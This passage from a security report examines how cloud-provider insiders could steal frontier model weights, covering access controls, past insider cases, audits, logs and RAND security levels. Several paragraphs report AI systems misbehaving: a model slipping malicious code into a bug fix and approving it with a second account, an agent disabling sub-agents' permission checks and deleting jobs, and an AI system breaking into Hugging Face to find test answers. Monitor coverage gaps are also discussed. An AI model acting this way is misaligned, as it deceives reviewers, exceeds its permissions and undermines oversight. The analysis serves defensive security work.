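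Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion fit its own staff better than a provider's. In the policy's record of changes, it explains that it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it considered more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. That second reason fails if "insider" also covers thousands of people at three cloud companies, though the argument about jailbreaks still holds.

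The current policy is stricter about models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even insiders with the most access, including the developer's own chief executive, couldn't do catastrophic harm. It would be odd to guard against the chief executive but not against an executive at the company that owns the servers. But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to them alone. It also suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft, which develop models themselves, joined such a regime, Anthropic could rely on the agreement and stop defending against them.

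Anthropic is also starting to depend less on providers. On 19 October 2026, it added physical security and platform security to its public goals because its own data centres and its use of bare-metal servers were growing. It aims to complete most of its planned security improvements by July 2027. In a data centre that Anthropic controls, the people who could order someone to open a server would work for Anthropic, so the same question about orders from above would arise there.

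### Opening the rack

Google (2024) is the fullest published account of how a provider can limit what its own technicians do at a server. It describes defences against insiders who are already allowed on the data centre floor. These defences cover what Google calls the physical-to-logical space, which runs from arm's length of a machine to the software running on it.

Google first limits what a person at the rack can access. It removes or disables ports that anyone could plug a device into, and locks the remaining ones in firmware. Where the hardware allows, machines check the identity of attached devices. In some cases Google encloses the rack in a locked cabinet that raises an alarm if someone tampers with it.

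Software on the baseboard management controller (BMC) or in the operating system then watches for signs of interference and reports login attempts, newly attached devices and cabinet alarms. If the machine can prove that its BMC started with genuine firmware, Google has more reason to trust these reports.

Google's systems combine the reports into a small number of high-risk events. One might be a rack door alarm followed by a signal that someone has opened a server in that rack. Programs on the exposed machines can then wipe sensitive data and shut down, the network can cut off the rack, and Google can restart the work elsewhere, even in another data centre.

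Google's description doesn't fully support its conclusion that an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data". The sensors have to notice the intrusion, and the wipe has to finish before the thief has read anything valuable. A technician making a repair would presumably set off some of the same signals, so the system needs a way to tell a repair from a theft, and whoever can mark a visit as a repair may be able to silence the alarm. One safeguard would be a cabinet that opens only for the technician assigned to a repair, and only after the software has moved the tenant's work off the machine. Google doesn't describe such a rule in this account, and it doesn't specify whether its locked cabinets cover the racks that hold GPUs or its own AI chips.

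Wiping a server on suspicion may interrupt a training job, but a large AI cluster that already recovers from several failures an hour can probably tolerate a few false alarms. Wiping the memory causes no permanent data loss if the tenant has saved copies elsewhere.

Google itself could get around these controls, because it writes the software that evaluates the alarms and employs the people who receive them. An executive who wanted the weights could have the cabinet opened and the alarm ignored, but this would involve the engineers who run the detection system, technicians and security guards, each of whom would know that something unusual had happened.

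### Who could sign a harmful update

If nobody can log in to a host, a software update becomes the most useful route for a thief with inside help. Under the companies' code review rules, a conspiracy would need three people at Amazon or two at Google, unless the update's author could hide the harmful code well enough that honest reviewers approved it.

One attacker can also pose as both the author and the approver of a change. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access. In ten runs the models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, according to rud.is, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. This would be harder at a cloud provider, which issues accounts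 only to its own staff, whereas anyone can register an account on such a project. An attacker would need to steal two employees' accounts, which may be easier than recruiting two employees.

The people who maintain the release pipeline may have more power than those who submit code through it. They could weaken a test, change the rule on reviewers or alter what the pipeline builds after the review. The key that signs Amazon's host software is hard to steal because only the pipeline can use it, but anyone who controls the pipeline can get software signed. A tenant would therefore want to know how many people must approve a change to the pipeline, as well as how many review an ordinary update.

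Several things could expose a harmful update. The source code's history should identify who wrote and approved it. Many engineers have a chance to find malicious code sent to the whole fleet, and a release to only a few hosts is itself suspicious. The thief also has to get the stolen weights out of the data center, and on a Nitro host any connection that a component opens on its own is grounds for an alert.

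Mathematical proof could add a check that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. If Amazon required a valid proof before each release of its verified isolation engine, a change that let the engine leak a customer's memory should fail. The engine doesn't yet run on Amazon's GPU servers. Someone could also alter the definition of a leak, so that definition would need as much protection as the code.

The provider holds nearly all this evidence. That is enough to catch a lone employee, because the company wants to find the thief. If the company's leaders ordered the theft, they would also control the logs and decide whether to investigate. The theft would then most likely be exposed by an employee who refused to help or who talked about it afterwards.

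A tenant can control the release of its own software but not the provider's. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) set out plans to require code review for its production software, a colleague's approval for temporary access to weights, and security team review of infrastructure changes. These measures protect the programs that Anthropic runs on a rented server, so a malicious update to the underlying host would bypass them.

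### Rights that pass to software

When a provider takes away its employees' logins, it has to give many of their rights to programs, which must then start machines, deliver keys, reset GPUs and install updates. Amazon's control plane and CoreWeave's repair controllers already do such work. A program with fixed code is easier to trust than a person with a shell, since colleagues can read the code and it can't be bribed, but anyone who can change its code or settings gains control of the rights it holds.

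AI agents make this harder, because an agent chooses its own commands. In an example Anthropic disclosed from its own systems, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many jobs. As rud.is points out, Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the damage. It was not monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents' activity. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

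That agent destroyed work, which people notice, whereas an agent that copied files would have left nothing missing. The case comes from an AI developer, not a cloud provider, but the same risk applies to any automated system with broad rights over hosts that hold weights.

Human approval of an agent's commands may be a weak safeguard. Anthropic found that its employees' reviews of commands from its coding tool seemed to offer little protection against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It attributes this to habit, because almost every command they review is harmless. Most users also approve code changes automatically. An engineer at a cloud provider who approves hundreds of routine repairs could easily develop the same habit, whether the requests come from a colleague or an agent.

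Monitoring by another AI model has done better in tests. In its February report Anthropic described a supervising model that caught 91% of 187 artificial attack scenarios, and 98 to 100% in two smaller sets. In practice, coverage limits it. By August, Anthropic's main monitor checked 25% of the consequential actions that agents took through common coding tools, and only 0.2% of most other agent activity. If it picks exchanges independently, the chance that it sees at least one exchange in a theft that takes 100 of them is

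1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Even then, the check happens after the event. An evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Agents also complicate the rule that two parties must approve a change. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, both may miss the same flaw or follow the same planted instruction. Using the same model for both roles may therefore offer little more protection than a single approver. Keeping a person, or at least a different model, in one of the roles would be safer.

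The people to watch are those who can set an agent's instructions, widen its permissions or exempt it from monitoring. A provider could require two people to make each of these changes and keep the agent's records where the agent cannot edit them. Anthropic plans something similar for its own development work by January 2027. It would keep central records and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The plan doesn't cover the cloud providers' automation, which can restart, update and reconfigure the hosts on which Claude runs.

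## What past insider cases show

Employees of technology companies and intelligence agencies have abused their access many times, but nobody has published a reliable rate. The closest figure comes from an internal Google document, reported by Vice in 2021, which shows that Google fired 80 people for security violations between 2018 and 2020. Google's parent company had about 119,000 employees at the end of 2019, so roughly 0.07% of its staff were fired for this over three years. That count includes people who only mishandled internal documents and leaves out everyone Google didn't catch, so the share willing to steal could be lower or higher.

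Individual cases say more about which controls would have helped:

| Case | Access | Loss | How it came out | Would removing administrator logins have stopped it? | Would a second person's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden, US National Security Agency (NSA), 2012–13 | Systems administrator, then analyst | About 1.5 million documents | Newspapers published some of them | Only in part | Probably, for copying to removable media |
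| Google engineer, 2010 | Engineer who kept services running | Teenagers' call logs and other account data | Complaints to Google | Probably | Probably |
| Twitter engineer, 2015 | Engineer who kept services running | Data on more than 6,000 users, for Saudi Arabia | Reportedly a tip from Western intelligence officials | Probably not | Probably |
| Twitter takeover, 2020 | Staff accounts that outsiders stole | Control of celebrities' accounts | Fraudulent public posts | No | Probably |
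| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Customer support agents who took bribes | Personal data on about 69,000 customers | Monitoring, then a ransom demand | No | Only for bulk lookups |
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Engineer's ordinary access to documents | Thousands of pages on AI hardware | Google learned of his start-up | No | No |

### An administrator who copied files for months

Snowden's job was the closest to that of a cloud provider's operator. He worked for a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, where his duties included moving large numbers of files between servers. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began mass downloads in July 2012 with two ordinary tools that the agency kept on its network for administrators. He then used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal network drives, and persuaded several colleagues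 to share their login details.

Snowden's copying set off no alerts because it looked like part of his job. When a fellow administrator asked why his storage had grown unusually large, Snowden gave a reason that fitted his duties. In 2013 he moved to an analyst's post with access to more documents. His new desk lacked the type of computer he had been using to get files out, so he drove back to his old building after hours. His employer reported him to NSA security on 5 June 2013, the day the first newspaper article appeared and almost eleven months after the downloads began. Vetting had not stopped him either, as he held a top-secret clearance and had passed a polygraph test in 2012.

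The Intercept (2016) reported that Snowden called the committee's report "rifled with obvious falsehoods". The committee's staff did not interview him or his co-workers, so the report's account of the borrowed passwords is second-hand. Its description of the copying has stronger evidence behind it because it draws on the NSA's own reconstruction.

Without administrator rights, Snowden could not have opened his colleagues' drives, but he could still have collected the pages available to his ordinary account. The committee favoured controls on taking data out: software that detects the misuse of download tools, disabled ports on the computers of staff who don't need them, and a second person for every transfer to removable media. It concluded that these would have greatly reduced the theft or stopped it. The equivalent for model weights is to require a second person's approval for any large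 transfer off the provider's network, which would catch a thief however they got to the file.

### The NSA's two-person rule

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, blamed the leak on too many people having access. He told Congress that the agency had at least 1,000 systems administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). In July 2013 he announced that administrators would need another administrator present to access or move key information. CBS News reported that he had about 15,000 sites to convert, some of which had only one administrator. A small GPU cloud with one engineer on the night shift would have the same problem.

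The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, points to a precedent for two-person control in the US Navy after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold encryption secrets. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier estimates that two-person control can double personnel costs, and argues that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, planned to cut the number of administrators by 90%.

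Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40 security measures the NSA had adopted after the leak. The agency had fully carried out two and partly carried out two more, including two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. The auditors still found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

The NSA had not cut the number of people with privileged access, either. Before the leak it didn't know how many there were, because it had tracked them in a manual spreadsheet that it no longer had. It withdrew some users' rights, made them reapply, and reported the result as a reduction. The number then rose steadily. The same happened with staff authorised to copy files to removable media, the method Snowden used to get his documents out.

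The NSA replied that it had acted urgently and significantly reduced its risks, and that no single measure could remove them all. That seems fair, but the agency had suffered a famous theft and Congress was checking on its progress, and it still hadn't finished after three years. A cloud provider that announces a rule of two may well have hosts where it hasn't applied the rule yet.

### Engineers who looked up users

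Google's case in 2010 and Twitter's in 2015 both involved site reliability engineers. Google dismissed its engineer in July 2010 after complaints that he had looked into teenagers' accounts, including their Google Voice call logs. It responded partly by spending more time auditing its logs, which catches misuse only afterwards. Under Google's current rules, the engineer would need a colleague's approval and a reason that the colleague or software could check. It would be hard to invent a plausible reason for opening a particular teenager's call logs.

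US prosecutors said the Twitter engineer looked up more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia, including those of government critics, although his job didn't require him to see users' private data. Twitter's managers confronted him in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Removing server logins would probably have made little difference, because staff could see user records through internal tools. If those tools had required approval, he would have had to justify thousands of requests, but a colleague who approved them by habit might still have let many through. Microsoft's digital escorts had the same weakness.

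### People who needed the data

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customers' details. The agents had to open customer records to do their jobs, and requiring a second person to approve every lookup would have been impractical. A limit on how many records each agent could open would have reduced the damage. Coinbase said its monitoring had caught individual agents in the preceding months and that it had dismissed them. After the criminals demanded $20 million, Coinbase connected the incidents to one campaign.

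Ding's is the best documented AI case. He joined Google in 2019 and wrote software to make GPUs more efficient for machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). The files he took described Google's TPUs, GPUs and network cards. Prosecutors said he pasted the contents into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Google detected a later upload in December 2023. It discovered the earlier ones only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company.

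A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The judge later set aside the espionage counts, finding that the evidence didn't show Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but The Standard reported that the theft counts stood. In September he was sentenced to a year minus one day in prison and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports of his fine differ, with Business Today (2026) giving $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, giving $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

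Less than a year in prison may not deter someone who hopes to build a company on what they steal. Courts can impose longer sentences, such as the 46 months the Justice Department reported for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files, some on missile detection, from a firm near Los Angeles.

Restricting host logins would not have stopped Ding, because he never needed administrator rights. An AI developer's own researchers are in a similar position if their work gives them readable weights, and no restriction the cloud provider places on its own staff changes that. The developer has to decide how many researchers need the files themselves and how many only need to run the model. A terabyte of weights is too large to paste into a notes app, so a cap on outgoing traffic would hamper a researcher stealing weights much more than it would have hampered Ding.

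### Outsiders with staff powers

In July 2020, outsiders phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the company's IT help desk, and got them to enter their passwords on a fake login page. They used the employees' logins and Twitter's support tools to target about 130 user accounts, and posted a cryptocurrency scam from 45 of them, including Barack Obama's. Requiring a second employee to approve changes to prominent accounts would probably have stopped the attackers, unless they could approve their own requests from another stolen staff account.

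In July 2026, an attacker gained administrative rights at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being an employee or deceiving one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that broke in through the company's data processing, took control of servers, and collected credentials that let it move between clusters. The models behind it were OpenAI's, and according to Fortune (2026) they were looking for answers to a test. Removing staff accounts doesn't remove the powers an intruder can gain through a software flaw, so a provider also has to restrict what its machines and their credentials can do.

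### Why silence about weights proves little

There appears to be no public case of a cloud provider's employee copying a tenant's model weights. Nanos and colleagues describe many ways GPU clouds exposed their customers and mention no such theft, but they were testing clusters rather than investigating past crimes.

The closest public cases involve people who received the weights legitimately. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. In 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both leaks became known because someone published the files.

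In all six cases in the table, the full theft came out only after the thief, a victim or another outsider did something that others could see. Monitoring caught some of Coinbase's agents and one of Ding's uploads, but neither theft in full. The table can't include thieves who never drew attention to themselves. A thief who wants to use a model privately has no reason to draw attention, and the original stays in place and keeps working, so the owner doesn't notice anything missing.

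A little arithmetic shows how much silence is worth. Let p be the chance that an employee of some provider stole a frontier model's weights in a given period, and d the chance that the public would know by now if it had happened. If nobody has reported a theft, the chance that one took place is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd).

Suppose that, before considering the lack of public reports, the chance that a theft has occurred is 5%. If the public would hear of nine thefts in ten, the lack of reports reduces that chance to about 0.5%. If the public would hear of only one in five, the chance falls only to about 4%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows what share of weight thefts would become public. The share is probably low for thefts by a state that runs the stolen model on its own computers, and higher for thefts by a criminal who tries to sell copies.

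The lack of public reports of theft is decent evidence that it isn't frequent and careless. If operators were regularly taking frontier models to sell, some copies would probably have appeared online, as Llama and Mistral's model did. It provides little evidence against a rare theft by someone careful, and the largest models have been on rented servers for only a few years.

Companies also have reasons to keep such incidents quiet. Gawker reported Google's 2010 dismissal about two months after it happened. The press reported the Twitter engineer's case in 2018, almost three years after he left the country. A cloud provider that caught an employee copying a model might be required by contract to tell the tenant, but neither company would gain much by telling anyone else.

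## How a tenant can check what a provider says

A lack of reported thefts tells a tenant little, so it needs evidence about the controls themselves. It can get seven kinds, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Proof | Who vouches for it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Provider | Anything the provider leaves out or gets wrong |
| Contract term | Provider, with a legal duty | A theft that nobody discovers |
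| SOC 2 Type II report | Auditor the provider pays | Dangerous access that the provider's own rules allow |
| Outside design review | Security firm the provider pays | Differences between the design and the running machines |
| Tenant's own tests | Tenant | Anything the tenant can't reach from its servers |
| Access logs | Provider's software | Access by routes the software doesn't record |
| Signed hardware report | Chipmaker or provider | Flaws in approved software, and attacks on an opened server |

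Even a provider's statement can be useful if it is specific enough to disprove. One proven login would disprove Amazon's claim that nobody can log in to a Nitro host, but a promise to "restrict" access is almost impossible to disprove. A provider can still mislead by omission, as Microsoft did when it left its foreign engineers out of the security plan it gave the Pentagon.

### What Amazon's contract promises

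Amazon states in its public AWS service terms, last updated in May 2026, that AWS personnel "do not have access to Your Content on AWS Nitro System EC2 instances". It adds that they have "no technical means or APIs" to read, copy or change that content, or the content of an encrypted drive attached to such a machine. Amazon also promises to authenticate, authorise and log every use of the commands that its staff use to run the system.

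This promise is much firmer than the one in the standard customer agreement, which lets AWS access content when necessary to maintain or provide its services. However, the firmer promise covers only EC2 machines and their attached encrypted drives, not copies of the weights in Amazon's object storage or on an unencrypted drive.

The Nitro clause doesn't include a remedy, so a tenant would have to rely on the limited remedies in the customer agreement. The tenant can terminate if AWS doesn't correct a serious breach within 30 days of notice, but it can already close its account for any reason. Neither side is liable to the other for lost profits or for the value of the tenant's content. AWS also caps its total liability at what the tenant paid for the services concerned in the previous 12 months, except where the law forbids this.

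Suppose a tenant paid $20 million for servers in that year and lost a model that cost $78 million to train, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4. The tenant could recover at most $20 million. It might recover much less, because the agreement excludes the value of the content. AWS can also change the agreement by posting a new version. A large AI developer can probably negotiate better terms, and should ask for a duty to report any staff access and a higher liability cap for stolen weights.

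The clause still has some value. The agreement provides the services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure, but the service terms prevail where the two conflict, so the Nitro promise should still apply. If it does, AWS would breach the contract by quietly adding a login, which gives its lawyers a reason to object.

### What a SOC 2 auditor checks

A SOC 2 Type I report covers whether a company's security controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. The company chooses its own controls to meet general criteria, such as limiting access to authorised people. The auditor tests those controls, often by checking samples of records.

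The criteria don't require a provider to remove root logins or to have two people approve each one. Suppose a GPU cloud requires a manager to approve every engineer's root account and review the list each quarter. If the records show that managers did this, the auditor can report that the control worked, even if 40 engineers can each read any tenant's memory. The same applies to passwords for the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), if the provider included BMCs in the system it asked the auditor to examine.

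Sampling also limits what an auditor can find. If staff logged in 1,000 times during the period and someone used one of those logins to steal weights, an auditor who checks 25 logins at random has a 2.5% chance of checking that one. Even then, the theft might look like a properly approved repair.

CoreWeave has a SOC 2 Type II report that covers its Bare Metal and Kubernetes services, the two products an AI developer is most likely to rent. The company's public description of the audit's scope doesn't mention staff root access or BMCs. The full report might cover them, but providers normally show such reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

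A tenant should read the audit report's description of the system, its list of controls on host logins and BMCs, and the exceptions the auditor found. The tenant should also check whether the report leaves out subcontractors, as the rules permit. A GPU cloud that rents space in someone else's data centre may have left the owner's guards and technicians out of its audit.

### NCC Group's review of Nitro

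Amazon went further and hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of the Nitro System. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the firm's report, describe the work. They examined seven claims:

1. No employee can log in to the host.
2. No administrative command can reach customer content on the host.
3. No employee can reach customer content on the server's local drives or on encrypted network drives.
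4. No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every use of an administrative command requires authentication and permission.
6. Amazon logs every use.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

The reviewers interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and watched demonstrations by screen sharing. They also read five internal documents on the controls on operators, the original security design, the keys that EC2's components use to identify each other, the tokens that authorise commands, and the release pipeline. Amazon kept these documents on its own system, allowed no copies, and redacted parts of the one on the pipeline.

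NCC Group concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice president Liguori quotes the overall finding that there were no gaps "as a matter of design" that would compromise the claims. The review carries more weight than Amazon's own account because outsiders saw how the commands work. They found no command that could reveal customer content, move it somewhere an employee could read it, or weaken its protection.

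The review describes limits on operators that Amazon's public documents cover less fully. An operator needs a short-lived token to use a command, and a quota limits how many machines the operator can affect in a given time. There is no emergency procedure to bypass these rules. Redford and Kuan say a malicious operator could do damage comparable to that of a small hardware failure, in which some customers might lose their machines but not their data.

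But the reviewers didn't test a running server or examine in depth how Amazon implemented any component. Redford and Kuan write that NCC Group can't vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told it, or confirm that Amazon built the system as designed. The scope excluded the Nitro Hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their software, the firmware, physical security, and a general assessment of the services that control EC2. The review therefore doesn't establish whether an insider in those control services could substitute a false server key when a tenant attaches an encrypted drive.

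The evidence for the seventh claim, on software releases, seems the weakest. Redford and Kuan conclude that even a malicious Nitro developer couldn't slip in unauthorised functions, but they rely partly on the incentives of the people who approve changes, which a bribe would alter.

The review is also more than three years old, and NCC Group gave no assurance about later changes. Since then Amazon has introduced rack-scale GPU systems, a new generation of the Nitro Card and the Nitro Isolation Engine. A tenant renting a P7 rack could reasonably ask for a new review that covers the rack's switches and tests the real machines.

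### What a tenant can test for itself

Tenants can test the running machine themselves, which NCC Group didn't do. SemiAnalysis's tests of GPU clouds could catch careless settings, such as the key that opened every server in one provider's cluster.

SemiAnalysis could learn much less about who can use the key. A tester on a rented server cannot see how many employees have a copy, whether a manager has to approve its use, or whether anyone reads the provider's logs. If the provider has properly closed the BMC network to tenants, the tester also cannot tell whether two employees can use that network or 200. The providers also supplied the test clusters, which may have differed from those their ordinary customers get.

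Tests can prove that a route to the weights exists, but they can't rule out others. They work best on bare metal, where the tenant has root. The tenant should repeat them after each repair, since the provider's staff may have changed something.

A tenant can test far less at Amazon. Under the service terms, customers give up any right to physical access to the servers, and the customer agreement forbids them to reverse-engineer AWS's software. Even if a tenant finds no sign of an operator login in its virtual machine, Amazon could still have one in the hypervisor that the tenant cannot see.

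### What Google's access logs leave out

A tenant who receives a log can see what staff did as well as what they could do. Amazon logs its operators' commands, but Redford and Kuan report that the log belongs to the Nitro development team. Google gives customers their own log, Access Transparency, which is on by default for every organisation that uses its cloud.

According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, each log entry gives the resource, the action, the time and the reason. It also gives the employee's job type, employer and country, but not their name. Entries also identify access by AI support agents. An entry marked as a data read means the person had permission to read customer data, but doesn't confirm that they did.

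If the reason given for an access is a support case, the log entry includes the case number, and the tenant knows whether it opened that case. If Google started the work itself, it doesn't share its internal ticket number, so the tenant has to trust the explanation. A sensible rule would raise an alarm whenever someone at Google reads data on a project that holds weights and the tenant has no open support case.

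Some access never appears. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the cases:

- The law forbids Google to tell the customer.
- The customer gave the employee access through its own permission settings. Google records this in a separate audit log, if the customer has turned it on.
- The access doesn't target customer data.
- The employee sees only names, such as those of storage folders or virtual machines.
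- Google's standard automated systems make the access, using code that has passed review.

The last exclusion matters most when an insider works through software. If reviewers approved a program without noticing that it copied weights, the copying would leave no entry. Google also keeps a record of exceptions to its code-review rules, but Google Cloud (2020) stated that customers can't see it, and Google still described it as internal in 2025.

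Google's documents don't make clear whether a login to the host would appear in its logs. Google Cloud's principles for administrative access treat any access that could let a person see customer content as human access, which the logs should cover, so an approved shell session on a host running a tenant's model should produce an entry. But an engineer who logs in to repair a driver isn't targeting customer data, so the third exclusion might apply. The published log format describes calls to internal APIs and doesn't mention shell sessions. Google also doesn't say that customers receive the transcripts it keeps of emergency sessions.

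Whether staff access is logged also depends on the service. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, and Cloud TPU. It says that staff access to customers' data in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, "isn't always logged". A developer who wants these records would do better to run its model on rented machines than to upload it to Vertex AI.

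### Approving access before it happens

Access Approval, an optional service, lets the tenant refuse an access request before anyone at Google acts on it. The tenant's approvers are notified of each request and can approve or deny it, and they can later revoke an approval. Google signs each request cryptographically, and the tenant can have Google sign with the tenant's own key.

According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, Access Approval has the same exclusions as the logs, so a host repair that Google doesn't count as access to customer data may need no approval. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox has the same gap. Google can also approve a request automatically during an urgent outage, and marks it "auto approved" in the record. It turns automatic approval off for customers of two of its data-sovereignty offerings, so a developer worried about insiders could ask for the same setting.

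Google's software writes these logs and enforces these approvals, so a tenant that relies on them is still trusting Google. The tenant can test the normal access process by opening a support case that requires someone to look at harmless data, then checking that it receives both the approval request and the log entry. This test wouldn't detect an employee who bypassed that process.

### Reports signed by the hardware

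Attestation is the strongest of the seven proofs because the tenant's key server can act on it automatically, and because a report signed by a chipmaker doesn't depend on the provider's word.

Most of these reports cover the processor, the GPU and the tenant's own software, but not the provider's other components. CoreWeave says it is developing a system that would use hardware attestation to check its GPUs, data processing units (DPUs) and CPUs, from firmware to running software. If tenants can read the results, they could check whether the provider has altered a DPU, which bare-metal customers currently struggle to do.

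### Questions to put to a provider

1. How many of your employees can get root on the hosts we rent, and how many must agree each time? Ask to see the relevant controls in the full SOC 2 report.
2. Who holds the passwords for our servers' BMCs, and who can change the firmware on the BMCs and DPUs? Ask for the names of the roles in the contract, and scan for an open management network yourself.
3. Will every staff login to a host, BMC or DPU appear in our logs, even in an emergency? Ask for a sample entry of each kind, then request a harmless repair and see what arrives.
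4. Has an outside firm tested the type of machine we are renting, including its firmware and physical security? Ask for the complete review and read its list of exclusions.
5. If an employee copies our weights, how soon must you tell us, and what will you pay? Ask for a contract term that gives a deadline and an amount.
6. Can our key server refuse to release the key if you change the software beneath our model? Ask for a signed hardware report, and find out who holds the signing key.

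## Which security level each arrangement could support

Once a provider has answered those questions, the tenant has to decide whether the answers are good enough, and that depends on the attacker it expects. RAND's five security levels match each kind of attacker with the measures that should stop it:

| Level | Attacker the system should usually stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
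| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | Attacks that a top state can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | The handful of operations such a state cares about most |

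Security experts from government and industry helped RAND draw up a list of measures for each level. A system at one level must also have the measures of every level below it. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks for security teams, not as a formal standard. Nobody certifies providers at SL3, so any claim that a provider has reached it is a judgement.

RAND first counts insiders as attackers at SL3, though it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A system can fail even SL1, the lowest level, because of how its staff log in. SL1 prohibits shared accounts, so the GPU cluster where SemiAnalysis found shared root logins would have failed it.

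### The measures that concern operators

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Nobody has permanent access. People work with the weights through restricted software, a capped connection or an isolated network | All outside connections pass through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code | Only essential production work may connect from outside. No spare route exists if someone loses a key |
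| Approval | Two people approve each change to sensitive code. Several, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights | Changes to the code that handles weights wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues can object | Several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network |
| Insiders | Background checks, with new screening every six months for people with access | Monitoring modelled on the US programme for staff who handle nuclear weapons | Personal protection for people who handle sensitive material |
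| Confidential computing | Not on the list | Required where available, with protection against physical attack | Weights stay on an isolated network or inside tamper-proof devices |
| Physical access | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route | A separate room that no one or two people can enter without further approval | Armed guards, and nobody works on the system alone |

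Most of these measures concern the developer's own staff, but some also apply to the provider. At SL3, RAND allows no third-party service access to the weights, and requires any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material to match the developer's own security. The dispute over Anthropic's policy raised the same issue, because the two sides disagreed about whether a provider's staff were insiders. At SL4, third parties may never enter the protected area around the weights. Read strictly, this rule would keep a cloud provider's technician away from a running server. RAND probably doesn't mean to rule out renting, because it suggests that a specialised cloud service might reach SL4 where a standard one could not.

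RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a capped connection, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. An operator with root on a host can make copies, so a GPU cloud with 40 such engineers would exceed the limit of 20 even without counting the developer's own staff. The experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some wanted access cut to a few dozen people at most, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

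They also argued about capping outgoing traffic. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests that the hardware let out no more than 5% of the model's size in a year. For a model of 1 TB, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the model could produce only

1,600 ÷ 4 = 400 tokens per second,

which is far too little for a large commercial service. A developer could run many protected sites, each with its own cap, but 20 of them could together leak the equivalent of a full copy in a year. This may be why some of the experts thought a cap would badly harm legitimate use. The cap suits training and research much better, because few results need to leave the building.

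### The arrangements compared

The table below compares the providers' ordinary services with ten of RAND's measures. "Partly" means the measure is in place only in some cases or the tenant can buy it as an extra. "Unpublished" means the provider's public statements don't establish whether the measure is in place.

| Measure | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | GPU cloud, managed cluster | GPU cloud, bare metal |
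|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: no operator can read the weights freely | Met | Partly | Unmet | Unmet | Partly |
| SL3: no permanent access | Met | Partly | Met | Partly | Unpublished |
| SL3: two people approve changes to host software | Met | Partly | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| SL3: staff with access screened every six months | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unmet | Unpublished | Unpublished |
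| SL4: separate room for the tenant's servers | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Partly | Partly |
| SL4: confidential computing that resists physical attack | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
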